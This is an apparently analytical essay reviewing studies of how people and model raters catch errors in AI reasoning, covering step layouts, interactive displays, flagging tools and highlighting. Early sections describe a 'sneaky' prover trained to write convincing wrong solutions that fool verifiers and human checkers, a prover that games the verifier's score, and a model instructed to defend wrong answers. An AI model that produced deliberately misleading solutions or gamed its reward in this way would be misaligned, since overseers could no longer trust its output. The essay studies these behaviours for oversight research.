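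OpenAI gives two sneaky answers to the question about the age of Shawna's father, which is 45. In round 1, the model correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both round 3 multiplications are correct, so a contractor who checks only the arithmetic will accept the answer, but one who compares each line with the question can reject it, because the model repeats "three times as old" just before it multiplies by 5.

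Early sneaky solutions may also have been easier to reject because they looked odd. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to pick out the sneaky prover's solution from a random pair, one from the sneaky prover and one from the helpful prover. It was almost always right by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last. The model probably relied on surface features, and people may have noticed some of the same ones. If so, part of the high detection rate in early rounds came from style, and contractors had to find the actual error only once the sneaky solutions no longer looked different.

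### Ten contractors over a month

Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because the contractors judged the rounds from earliest to latest over about a month. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results, and these would have opposite effects.

Practice would raise accuracy in later rounds, as contractors got quicker at the sums, learned the model's usual mistakes, and perhaps realized that most of its solutions were wrong. This would hide part of the fall in accuracy, so the later solutions would be even harder to judge than the curve suggests. Fatigue would lower accuracy in later rounds, and could produce a falling curve even if the solutions hadn't changed. The order was the same for everyone, so the data can't separate these effects from a change in the solutions. The main experiment avoided this problem by randomizing which solutions each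 contractor saw.

Another weakness is that there were only ten contractors, which makes the curve noisier but doesn't bias it in a particular direction. If one of them lost interest halfway through and dropped from 80% to 50%, the average would fall by three points. In the main experiment, with 75 people, the same change would move the average by less than half a point.

Contractors probably caught more errors in every round with the one-minute limit than they would have with 45 seconds, and the extra time may also have made the fall in detection across rounds less steep. An early solution full of mistakes has errors in its first few lines, so 15 extra seconds would hardly matter there, but on the paint problem they could determine whether a contractor reaches the error at all. Differences between the pilot's figures and the main experiment's therefore can't be attributed to the solutions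 alone.

### A model rewarded only for being convincing

The same pilot included a variant of the training that assigned the prover no role and rewarded it with the verifier's score, whether its answer was right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, because by then it had learned to get high scores from the verifier without solving the problem. They then added right and wrong solutions from throughout the round to the verifier's training data.

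The verifier generally became harder to exploit. Across a range of verifier sizes, the prover needed more and more training before its accuracy collapsed. Among verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute or less, larger ones learned to resist this attack in fewer rounds. The verifiers' resistance to other attacks improved only in some cases.

People's accuracy on this model's solutions did not change significantly over the three rounds tested, and the researchers conclude they have no evidence that the variant makes solutions more legible to humans. A verifier can therefore get better at judging a model's solutions without a measurable change in how well people judge them. The match between small models and people in the main experiment may depend on how the prover is trained.

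The finding is weak. If the change in accuracy between rounds varied across contractors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for ten contractors would have a standard error of about 3 points, and only a change of about 7 points or more would be statistically significant. The verifier in this test also had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, the only size at which the researchers saw its resistance fall in some later rounds. The contractors' accuracy may have changed little because the training was working poorly.

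The flat result makes it a little more likely that the sneaky solutions became harder to judge. If a month of judging had tired the contractors, their accuracy should have fallen on these solutions too, unless the solutions were getting easier to judge at the same time. The argument would be stronger if the researchers had said how they mixed the two sets of solutions over the month, and if both sets had covered the same number of rounds.

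### Step structure and the errors people miss

The later sneaky solutions show that orderly, fully explained reasoning can contain a serious error, and the pilot suggests that people miss more of these errors as the solutions improve. The paint solution includes reasons for dividing, rounding and splitting the bill, but its answer is wrong.

Like the main experiment, the pilot never compared steps with running text. Between rounds, the model changed its wording, the number of mistakes and where it put them, any of which could have lowered detection. There is no sign in the samples that the later solutions had more steps. The exam solution from round 0 is a series of short lines, most with one small claim, while the paint solution is written in paragraphs of several sentences. The more finely divided exam solution is much easier to reject, but mainly because nearly every line contains nonsense.

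How much steps help probably depends on the kind of error. Putting each calculation on its own line should help with the paint problem, because the wrong division would no longer be in the middle of a paragraph. It would help less with the problem about Shawna's father, where each calculation is correct and the mistake is in what the model chose to multiply. To catch that mistake, a reader needs each step to show which fact from the question it uses.

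The pilot also measured only whether contractors rejected a solution and didn't ask where the error was, so someone who rejected the paint solution because of the odd algebra counted the same as someone who noticed the division. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on oversight, includes experts' notes describing the errors, which could help test whether people can locate them. Researchers produced some of the flaws by prompting models to introduce mistakes, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. *FindTheFlaws* expresses the hope that such flaws cover different kinds of error from those that adversarial training finds. A model trained to beat a small verifier will learn to make errors that the verifier misses, as happened with the firewood solution, but people may not miss the same errors.

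*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a test in which the checker could ask questions. One model received the right answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions and instructions to defend a wrong one, while a smaller model questioned it for up to 12 rounds. The smaller model accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs when the other argued for it directly, and in 9.1% when it used a more strategic approach. These rates are low, but the judge was a model with no time limit, and the test covered only two ways of deceiving it. The contractors in OpenAI's pilot could not ask questions and had to decide for themselves which lines to spend their one minute on.

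Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that, as training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. These results come from tests with different time limits and numbers of people, but they fit two explanations. Training may have made correct solutions clearer and the errors in wrong ones harder to spot. Or contractors may have become more willing to accept anything written in the style that training produced, which would raise their accuracy on correct solutions and lower it on wrong ones. Half the solutions in the main experiment were wrong, which limits how much the second explanation can account for. The experiment doesn't rule that explanation out, though, because overall accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer of the wrong solutions.

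## Six layouts of the same reasoning compared

In OpenAI's experiments, training changed what the model wrote, and the layout changed along with it. Lim and colleagues instead kept the problem and the model fixed and varied the layout. They had GPT-5, in its August 2025 version, solve each problem in six ways, and asked 50 people to look for errors in the results. The layouts come from established ways of prompting a model:

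- Direct answer: the model gets the question and no request to reason.
- Ordinary chain of thought: the researchers add "let's think step by step" to the question.
- Majority-voted chain: the model solves the problem five times, and the most common answer wins.
- Plan then solution: the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- Ordered subproblems: the model splits the question into at most six smaller ones and answers them in turn, carrying each answer forward.
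- Filled-in template: the model retrieves a general method for this kind of problem and applies it to the case at hand.

The researchers' prompt for ordered subproblems includes a worked example in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The table shows a shortened version beside an invented ordinary chain.

| | Ordinary chain | Ordered subproblems |
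|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa, so she has 5 + 2 = 7. | How many apples does Anna have? Elsa has 5, so Anna has 2 + 5 = 7. |
| Step 2 | Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. | How many do they have together, given that Anna has 7? 5 + 7 = 12. |

Suppose someone plants an error in step 1, so that Anna has 8 apples. In the ordinary chain, the 8 reappears once, in the final sum. With ordered subproblems it reappears twice, first as an established fact and then in the sum. This gives a checker more chances to notice the error, but also more steps that could look like its source.

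The website showed every layout, including the ordinary chain, as a series of steps because people had to name the faulty step. Even the "direct" answers must have contained some working, since ten of the 25 people who named a faulty step in them picked the wrong one. The study therefore has no free-form solutions. It tests whether a plan, subquestions or a template helps a reader who already has steps, a narrower question than whether steps work better than prose.

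### Planting and rotating the errors

The problems came from GSM8K, HotPotQA (factual questions that require combining several passages) and BBH (logic and symbol puzzles). Lim and colleagues kept a problem only if GPT-5 answered it correctly in all six layouts, so that people would react to the layout and not to a wrong answer in one of them. Only 27 of 140 candidates passed, nine from each set.

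The filter makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removed the best material: the 113 rejected problems contained real model errors, because GPT-5 had got at least one layout wrong in each. The researchers then had to make artificial errors for the problems that were easiest for GPT-5.

The researchers inserted errors into solutions to nine of the 27 problems, three from each set. They changed one step of a correct solution and checked the result by hand. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. For math and logic problems, they inserted errors in all six layouts. For factual questions, they did so only in the ordered subproblems and the template, where they could alter a fact without changing the source passages. This produced 42 faulty solutions.

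Each person judged a single problem for errors but saw it in all six layouts, in random order. Some of the six solutions were faulty, and the researchers rotated which ones so that every layout appeared both with and without errors. For each solution, people chose "No error", a particular step or "I cannot determine". Two further problems tested how well people understood the structure and how much they trusted it.

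### What people caught and missed

The paper's main results table doesn't include a rate for missed errors (false acceptances), but the appendix gives the raw counts.

| Layout | Wrong solutions accepted | False alarms | Right step named, among those who named a step | Right step named, among all faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 of 26 (3.8%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% |
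| Ordinary chain | 2 of 24 (8.3%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% |
| Majority-voted chain | 3 of 46 (6.5%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% |
| Plan then solution | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% |
| Ordered subproblems | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% |
| Filled-in template | 1 of 27 (3.7%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% |

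The majority-voted row has larger counts because each person judged three chains there. The last column is calculated from the counts. Ordered subproblems has the largest drop from the published localisation rate to this column, because the published rate leaves out three people who answered "I cannot determine" for a faulty solution in that layout.

Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler chains of thought better support both detecting and locating errors. The counts support the claim about locating errors, at least against the plan and the template, but not the claim about detection, since people accepted a larger share of wrong solutions with the ordinary chain than with any other layout. That share was two of 24, which is too few misses to show that the ordinary chain is worse, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%.

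Across right and wrong solutions together, the ordinary chain and the direct answer each led to 46 correct judgments out of 50, the template to 45, the plan to 44 and the ordered subproblems to 43.

### Could the gaps be chance?

The false-alarm gaps could easily be due to chance. If ordered subproblems and the ordinary chain produced false alarms equally often, a gap at least as large as 5 of 24 against 2 of 26 would still appear about 24% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. For the plan against the ordinary chain, the probability is 42%. To tell a true rate of 8% from one of 21% fairly reliably, people would have to judge about 110 correct solutions in each layout, more than four times as many as they did.

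The ordinary chain's low false-alarm rate may also be partly due to the questions people were given. If the researchers spread people evenly over the three sets, about 17 of them had factual questions, for which the ordinary chain never contained an error. Factual answers would then make up about two thirds of the correct ordinary chains that people judged. The mix was different for the ordered subproblems, because some of their factual solutions were faulty. If people are less suspicious of factual answers than of arithmetic, this difference would have helped lower the ordinary chain's false-alarm rate. The results tables pool the three sets, so they can't show whether it did.

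The evidence for a difference in localisation is stronger. The ordinary chain (21 of 22) and ordered subproblems (19 of 21) barely differ, but the gap between the ordinary chain and the plan (12 of 21) would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time, and the gap between the chain and the template about 0.2%. These percentages assume that the judgments were independent, but they weren't. All 24 judgments of faulty plans came from at most six solutions, so about four people saw each. Two or three solutions with an ambiguous error could account for the plan's whole shortfall.

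The error labels for the plan layout may be ambiguous. People who named the right step then had to say what was wrong with it. None of the 12 who named the right step in the plan layout gave the type of error that the researchers had recorded, whereas 10 of 21 did for the ordinary chain. The labels are therefore worth rechecking. A plan also states an operation before the solution performs it, which could leave readers unsure whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

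Showing people the same problem in more than one layout probably made errors too easy to catch in all of them. Someone who has just read that Anna has 7 apples will notice when the next layout gives her 8, without checking the addition. People flagged 163 of the 173 faulty solutions, or 94%, which left little room for one layout to do better than another. Randomizing the order spreads this advantage evenly across the layouts but doesn't remove it. Zhou and colleagues, who compared interactive displays with a plain chain of thought, avoided the problem by giving each person only one format.

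The paper also mentions no deadline. The website recorded how long people spent on each item, but Lim and colleagues report none of the times, though they plan to release them. A layout that took twice as long to check would have scored the same. For a checker with 45 seconds, the time per item is the most important number missing from the study, because ordered subproblems restate earlier results and so take longer to read.

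### What people said they preferred

The paper contrasts these results with people's preferences, where the gaps are also small. Asked which layout was most helpful overall, 13 people chose the plan, 11 the ordinary chain, 11 the ordered subproblems, 7 the template, 3 the direct answer and none the majority-voted chain, while 5 saw no difference. The plan is therefore "most preferred" by two votes. Across eight more specific questions, the ordinary chain got the most votes, with 91 out of 400, against 87 for the plan and 83 for the subproblems.

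The specific questions are more revealing than the total:

| Which layout... | Ordinary chain | Plan then solution | Ordered subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| made it easiest to detect incorrect steps? | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong? | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| gave the most confidence in deciding whether to trust it? | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| helped people evaluate critically instead of just accepting? | 6 | 10 | 16 |

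The two layouts people said helped them find errors, the ordinary chain and the ordered subproblems, were also the two in which they located errors best. Their sense of being critical was less reliable. They clearly chose ordered subproblems as the layout that made them most critical, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate, so they may have felt critical partly because they saw faults that weren't there. This is a conjecture, since there were only five false alarms.

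Lim and colleagues also warn of misplaced trust in the preferred layouts. On a five-point scale, people said they would rely most on the ordinary chain (4.04), followed by the plan (3.88). They were least inclined to double-check the plan, although the difference from the ordinary chain was only 0.2 points and answers varied widely. But the researchers planted errors only in the detection task, so the solutions people rated for trust were all correct, and people were right to trust them. To show that a layout makes people trust too much, the researchers would also need trust ratings for wrong solutions.

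A reader short of time has to decide which step to check first. Extra structure did not help people agree on where to look. The researchers asked them which step contributed most directly to the answer, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was highest for the majority-voted chain, at 0.37, followed by the ordinary chain at 0.30, the plan at 0.26, the ordered subproblems at 0.19 and the template at 0.11.

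### Opinions about a step-by-step template

An earlier study, *IAO Prompting* (Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to structure. It claims that its template significantly improves people's ability to check reasoning steps and detect errors. The template divides each step into a subquestion, an input, an action and an output, usually laid out as a table row. The study used PaLM 2 and GPT-4, which date from 2023.

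One of their GSM8K examples compares running text with the template. Andrea has 52 apples, 8 more than Jamal, and half as many bananas as he has. Jamal has 4 more bananas than apples. Together they have 168 pieces of fruit. In running text, PaLM 2 put Andrea's fruit into a single expression, 44 + 8 + 48/2, and calculated 72 instead of 76, so its total was 164. With the template, the model put Andrea's 24 bananas in their own row and reached 168. The template helped the model here, but the example can't show whether it helps readers catch errors, because only the running text contains one.

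To test that, Diallo and colleagues recruited 120 crowdworkers. They used three question sets (algebra problems, yes-or-no general knowledge questions, and date puzzles) and took from each ten questions that the model had answered correctly in both formats and ten that it had answered wrongly in both. Workers saw both versions and said which they would prefer for spotting the mistake. They chose the template 86% of the time for algebra, 73% for general knowledge and 87% for dates.

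These results are opinions, since nobody had to find a mistake. The researchers didn't record whether anyone did, so the test provides no detection rate, false-alarm rate or localisation score. The question also told workers that the answer was wrong, which a checker has to work out. When the answers were right, the same workers found the template more useful only 12% of the time for algebra and 9% for general knowledge. Because the preference reverses depending on whether the answer is right, someone who doesn't yet know that can't use it.

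The two versions were separate attempts by the model, so they could also contain different errors. In one puzzle outside the human test, three friends swap books three times. PaLM 2 got the last swap wrong in its prose version. In its template version, it left out the middle swap and recorded the last one as changing nothing. Workers comparing a pair like this might prefer the version with the more obvious error.

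In another example, PaLM 2 made the same error in both formats. The question says a meeting has moved to tomorrow, 16 October 1924, and asks for the date ten days ago. Today is the 15th, so the answer is 5 October, but PaLM 2 subtracted ten days from the 16th and got 6 October. The template puts the wrong starting date in its own cell, where a careful reader can compare it with the question. But it also labels that date as the input, so a hurried reader may take it as given.

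### The same answer rewritten as numbered steps

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same solution both as marked steps and as prose, with or without a time limit. The closest experiment, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), used models as the checkers. It took solutions by three small open models and had one of them, Tulu 3.1, rewrite each solution as numbered steps. Each step had to contain one calculation, fact or deduction, and the final answer had to stay the same. Tulu also had to spell out any steps the original had skipped, so the rewriting added content as well as dividing the text.

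Three commercial models, acting as raters, then judged whether each answer was right. The researchers split the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without seeing the reasoning. The score is the average of the raters' accuracies in the four groups when they can see the reasoning, so a rater that accepts every answer scores 0.5 however many are right.

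| Model that wrote the solutions | Score on GSM8K, original | Change with numbered steps | Score on competition math, original | Change with numbered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.773 | −0.047 | 0.763 | +0.012 |
| Tulu 3.1 (8B) | 0.757 | −0.030 | 0.778 | −0.010 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.736 | −0.017 | 0.734 | +0.030 |

Numbered steps made the raters slightly worse on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and hardly mattered on harder ones. The drop probably has little to do with numbering, because rewriting the solutions in formal prose also lowered the score for all three models, and cutting repetition lowered it more than either, by up to 0.080. Any rewriting seems to remove some of the awkwardness that helps raters spot wrong solutions. A model that has to fill in the gaps in a wrong solution without changing its conclusion may also write the missing justification for an error.

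The average changes on competition math were small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. When the solutions came from Llama, numbered steps led raters to reject about 6 percentage points more of the wrong answers and accept about 4 points fewer of the right ones. For Tulu's solutions, the changes were about 3 and 5 points in the same directions. Each figure averages two groups of wrong answers or two groups of right ones. The steps seem to have made raters more suspicious in general, contrary to the worry that tidy steps make readers less careful. In the six-layout study, raters also wrongly rejected more right answers with the plan and the subproblems than with the ordinary chain, but these differences could be due to chance.

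People probably wouldn't respond in the same way. Zhu and colleagues compared their model raters with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition problems, using the original solutions. The models agreed moderately well with the students, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But without extended thinking, the models' accuracy rose from 55% with the answer alone to 85% with the reasoning, whereas the students' accuracy went from 83.6% to 80.9%. The students' figures correspond to 127 and 123 correct judgments out of 152 in each condition (reconstructed from the percentages), so the reasoning made no clear difference to them. They could apparently solve most of the problems themselves. Checkers with less time or less skill would depend more on the text, as the models did.

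New information did help the model raters. In Zhu and colleagues' reflect-and-rephrase method, a model compares a solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it with the doubtful steps marked. This raised the score for all three models on both math sets, by 0.024 to 0.083. For Llama's competition-math solutions, raters rejected about 11 percentage points more of the wrong answers and accepted about 3 points fewer of the right ones. That is a better tradeoff than numbering the steps produced, but the method requires several attempts at each problem and a model that can detect where they conflict.

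## Plain text against interactive step displays

Readers can skim a numbered list. Zhou and colleagues tested interactive displays, in which readers must press buttons to bring up a model's reasoning one step at a time. They first posted the study in October 2025, and the figures here come from the later version, accepted at IUI 2026, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Participants had no time limit, so the study shows how display affects checking at people's own pace.

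### Four displays of one solution

The project's website uses a short problem to show how the displays differ. A bathroom is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile is 6 inches across, and the question asks for the area in square feet, which is 50. Each student in the experiment saw solutions in one of four displays:

- **Plain text.** The solution is a static block of text that the reader scrolls through.
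- **Text blocks.** Each step has its own box with a heading, such as "Calculate width", and the sum 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
- **Code lines.** Each step is a line of a short program, such as one that divides the width in inches by 12. A side panel shows the current value of each quantity as the reader moves through the lines.
- **Graph.** Each quantity is a box, and lines marked with the operation join it to the quantities that depend on it. Readers can drag the boxes around.

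Unlike plain text, all three interactive displays also keep the problem visible to the left of the solution, list the key quantities and the goal in a summary, keep each quantity in one colour throughout, and let readers play, pause, and step forwards or back.

The researchers controlled the content more tightly than Lim and colleagues did in the six-layout study, where each layout came from a separate prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, first labelled the parts of each solution, and a second request turned that labelled version into each of the four displays. Some differences in content may have remained. In the website's example, the text blocks show 5 feet multiplied by 10 feet without showing where the 10 comes from, while the graph also shows 120 inches divided by 12 to get it. The website may have shortened the example, but if the displays in the study differed in this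 way, graph readers had more to check.

### Nine wrong solutions for every right one

The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates through classes at two US universities and randomly assigned each to one display. In a classroom, each student judged ten solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and nine each containing a different type of injected error. The error types range from miscalculations and wrong unit conversions to missing steps, and match those in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Students who judged a solution to be wrong also had to type in the faulty step. The researchers scored detecting an error and locating it separately, though the discussion of the results sometimes conflates the two.

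They dropped four students who had finished unusually quickly or slowly, because these students might have rushed or lost concentration. That is reasonable for a study of displays, but it removed some of the participants most like people checking solutions in a hurry.

The overall results combine right and wrong solutions. One graph shows accuracy on right solutions next to accuracy on each error type, but the text gives no percentages for it. The overall accuracy figures still limit how often students could have accepted wrong solutions, because each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. False acceptance is highest if every student in a group accepted the right solution, since all the mistakes were then on wrong solutions, and lowest if every student rejected it.

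| Display | Accuracy | Possible range of false acceptance | Localisation | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 18–29% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text blocks | 80.6% | 10–22% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code lines | 82.5% | 8–19% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 5–16% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Graph readers must have accepted fewer wrong solutions than plain-text readers, because the top of their range is below the bottom of the plain-text range. The ranges for text blocks and code lines overlap with the plain-text range, so in theory these displays could have brought no gain in detection, but that would require the share of students accepting the right solution to be 71 percentage points higher with text blocks than with plain text, and 90 points higher with code lines. If 80% of each group accepted the right solution, the false-acceptance rates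 would be about 27% for plain text, 19% for text blocks, 17% for code lines and 14% for the graph.

Accuracy is better evidence of error catching here than it usually is, because nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong. But the study provides very little evidence about false alarms. Each student judged only one right solution, so there were only about 31 such judgments per display. A display that made students more suspicious would have raised their accuracy even if it didn't improve their understanding. None of the four groups reached the 90% accuracy they would have had by rejecting every solution.

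Graph readers identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time and plain-text readers 66.1%. Guessing seldom finds the right step, so these results suggest that readers weren't rejecting solutions on suspicion alone. It isn't clear whether the percentages cover all wrong solutions or only the ones that students rejected. If they cover only the rejected ones, graph readers both caught and located the error in about 72% to 81% of all wrong solutions, and plain-text readers in about 47% to 54%, so graph readers are well ahead either way. Part of that lead may come from the answer box, because typing in the faulty step is easier when each step has a label than when a reader has to work out where one step of a paragraph ends.

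When 90 of 100 solutions are right, raising the detection rate from 73% to 86%, as in the estimate above, catches about one more wrong solution. A 10-point rise in false alarms would mean rejecting nine more right ones. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test with all nine error types would have taken 18 solutions per student, which they thought too tiring. They could have kept the test at ten solutions by giving each student five right and five wrong ones and rotating the nine error types across students, though this would have given fewer judgments per type.

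### How firm the differences are

The researchers compared displays with a test equivalent to pairing every student in one group with every student in the other and counting how often one outscored the other. Counting ties as half, students who read the graph outscored those who read plain text in about three of four pairs, and students who read text blocks or code did so in about two of three. The researchers report that all three advantages over plain text were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, with p-values of 0.047 for text blocks, 0.023 for code and 0.003 for the graph. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the displays made no difference.

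The result for text blocks is weaker than it looks. With about 31 students in each group, the published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction and 0.08 after it, above the usual threshold of 0.05. By the same calculation, the p-value for the graph's lead is well below 0.05 after the correction.

The paper also contains a reporting error. It gives the same result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for the overall tests of whether the four groups differed in accuracy, localisation and time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same statistic, so at least two of the three results are probably copying mistakes. The pairwise comparisons differ from one another, as they should, and are more reliable.

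Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive displays. The graph's five-point lead over text blocks could be real, but the groups were too small to establish it.

No difference in time between any two displays was significant either. Graph readers were about seven seconds faster than plain-text readers on average, but the standard deviation was about 41 seconds in both groups. The times rule out the explanation that the interactive displays raised accuracy by making people spend longer on each solution.

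All four averages are above the 45 seconds that OpenAI allowed its contractors, so a limit that short would have cut many students off. It could also change the ranking, because plain-text readers who are running out of time can jump to the last line, while those stepping through a solution may never reach it. The graph might help most under a deadline, though, if it lets people go straight to a doubtful link. Without a timed version of the experiment, either is possible.

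### Steps, colours, summaries or clicks

The interactive displays added several features at once, so the results give only weak evidence about which ones helped. Text blocks, which have no diagram or code, beat plain text by about 7 points, compared with 12 for the graph. This suggests that most of the gain comes from something all three interactive displays share, but that reading is tentative because the estimate for text blocks is uncertain.

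The study didn't isolate the effect of dividing solutions into steps, an obvious possible explanation for the difference between formats. That would have required a static version with marked steps and no buttons, colours or summary. The plain text may also have had steps already. Zhou and colleagues describe ordinary model output as step-by-step reasoning in a long static form, and plain-text readers also had to name a faulty step. If those steps were recognizable, the experiment mostly tested the effect of adding features such as buttons, colours and a summary.

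The problem summary might have helped even without the steps. For the bathroom problem, it gives the width as 10 tiles × 6 inches and the length as 20 tiles × 6 inches, then states the goal. This sets up most of the solution, and a reader can finish the problem mentally. The summary also repeats the numbers in the question, so a solution that uses 12 tiles instead of 10 should stand out. It would be less useful for catching a mistake in a later multiplication.

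Results by type of error could have tested this idea, but each display received only about 31 judgments of each type. The interactive displays tended to score higher on most types, but the difference was not significant for any single type. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefits apply across different kinds of error. With so few judgments, the data would look much the same if the benefits were concentrated in three or four types.

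Colour could work by making it easier to trace a number from line to line. It may also have a drawback, since highlighting key facts can speed up checking but make people trust wrong answers more.

Having to click buttons might slow readers down enough to test each step. The researchers instead suggest that the controls and summaries let people concentrate on relevant steps without reading everything. They logged every click but report no results from the logs, which could show whether students who stepped back more often caught more errors.

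They also asked readers of the interactive displays what they thought of each feature. The shares who were neutral or positive were:

| Feature | Text blocks | Code lines | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution side by side | 79% | 74% | 85% |
| Problem summary | 74% | 69% | 85% |
| Colours for quantities | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| One step at a time | 82% | 57% | 97% |

Code readers liked seeing one step at a time the least, but they were at least as accurate as readers of text blocks, most of whom didn't mind it. Either the step-by-step display was not what helped the code readers, or people are poor judges of what helps them. The figures also count neutral answers as approval, so they may overstate how popular each feature was.

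These results seem to conflict with the six-layout study, in which plans and templates made errors harder to locate than an ordinary chain of thought did. However, a plan or template gives the reader more text, and the error may appear in more than one place. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the reasoning largely the same and made it easier to see where each number came from.

### Flagging suspect steps in long reasoning

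A graph of five boxes is easy to read, but many current models write dozens or hundreds of sentences before answering. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, March 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system for reasoning of that length. ReasonDiag also divides reasoning into steps and draws the links between them, but it adds a judgment about which steps are wrong.

The system splits the reasoning into sentences and has a language model pick out those that make a checkable claim. For each claim, the model lists the earlier sentences that the claim depends on. A fact-checking tool then searches the web for evidence on factual claims. To check the logic, a language model translates the claim and its premises into formulas. A solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the claim follows from the premises. The system marks failures in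 red, along with the later steps that rely on them, and readers can click a marked step to see the reason.

One of the researchers' examples asks how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990 and subtracts to get 33. Putting the date and the subtraction on separate lines would show the reader two claims to check and let them choose where to start. Flagging the date would direct the reader to check it first, which saves time if the flag is right and wastes it if the flag is wrong.

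Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, in which people had marked the errors. On average, it flagged 80% of the real errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Many of ReasonDiag's false flags came in bursts, when it misjudged one early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it.

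In a piece of reasoning with 100 checkable sentences, ten of them wrong, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences at those average rates, eight correctly, and GPT-5 would flag about 15, six or seven correctly. Chen and colleagues prefer the longer list because a missed error can mislead the reader, while a false flag only takes time to check. That argument is weaker under a deadline, since a checker with time for only four flags would find 1.2 real errors on average with ReasonDiag and 1.7 with GPT-5. With any tool, a reader who assumes unflagged sentences are correct will accept the errors the tool missed.

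A real error in long reasoning also doesn't always make the answer wrong, because models often correct themselves. The people who marked errors in the 13 samples included ones that the model later fixed. Someone who rejects an answer because of one accurate flag may therefore be rejecting a correct answer. Every sample contained at least one error, so the number of flags ReasonDiag would put on flawless reasoning is unknown.

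In the user study, sixteen people from a university had a guided introduction to the system and then used it on two pieces of reasoning, a math problem with 97 steps and a question about baseball statistics. They had to judge whether the reasoning was correct, find the error and explain it, thinking aloud as they worked. On a seven-point scale, they rated the system 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging correctness. The paper gives no detection rates or times from these sessions, and no participants did the same tasks with plain text. Its claim that the system works better than reading plain text alone is therefore based on participants' opinions after a guided introduction.

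Participants' criticisms bear on whether the graph's success in Zhou and colleagues' study would extend to longer reasoning. One complained that when many lines crossed, they could not tell which steps were connected. Another found that the display led them to the error, but working out its cause still took a fair amount of reasoning. People could settle factual errors quickly because the system showed them evidence, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject.

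Many people also can't see the reasoning that such a tool would check. Chen and colleagues found in March 2026 that the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. ReasonDiag can work on a summary with dozens of steps, though in less detail. Both the system and the reader would miss an error that the summary leaves out.

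## Highlighted facts: faster checking and more trust in wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues changed colours, buttons and summaries together, so their study can't isolate the effect of colour. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested colour alone, under a time limit. HoT stands for highlighted chain of thought, a way of prompting a model to mark the facts it takes from the question. Nguyen and colleagues posted the work in March 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026, but they used models from 2024.

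The model first rewrites the question and puts numbered tags around its key facts, meaning phrases without which nobody could answer it. It then writes a solution and puts the same tags around the places that use those facts. On screen the tags become colours, so a fact has the same colour in the question and in the solution. In this shortened version of one of the paper's examples, bold stands for the colours:

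| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A family gets $0.50 for every 12 cans and brings in 144 cans. How much do they receive? | A family gets **$0.50** for **every 12 cans** and brings in **144 cans**. How much do they receive? |
| Solution | 144 / 12 = 12 sets, and 12 × $0.50 = $6. | **144** / **12** = 12 sets, and 12 × **$0.50** = $6. |

The 12 sets and the $6 have no colour because the model calculated them, and the method tags only facts from the question. The colours therefore mark the inputs to a calculation but not its result.

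### The same words with and without colour

For the human test, the researchers took 30 correct and 30 wrong highlighted responses from each of two datasets, GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K problems with changed numbers) and DROP (questions about a passage of text). They then removed the tags from these 120 responses to make 120 plain ones with the same wording. This experiment kept the text more constant than any other covered so far, but it doesn't compare steps with prose, because both groups read the same sentences.

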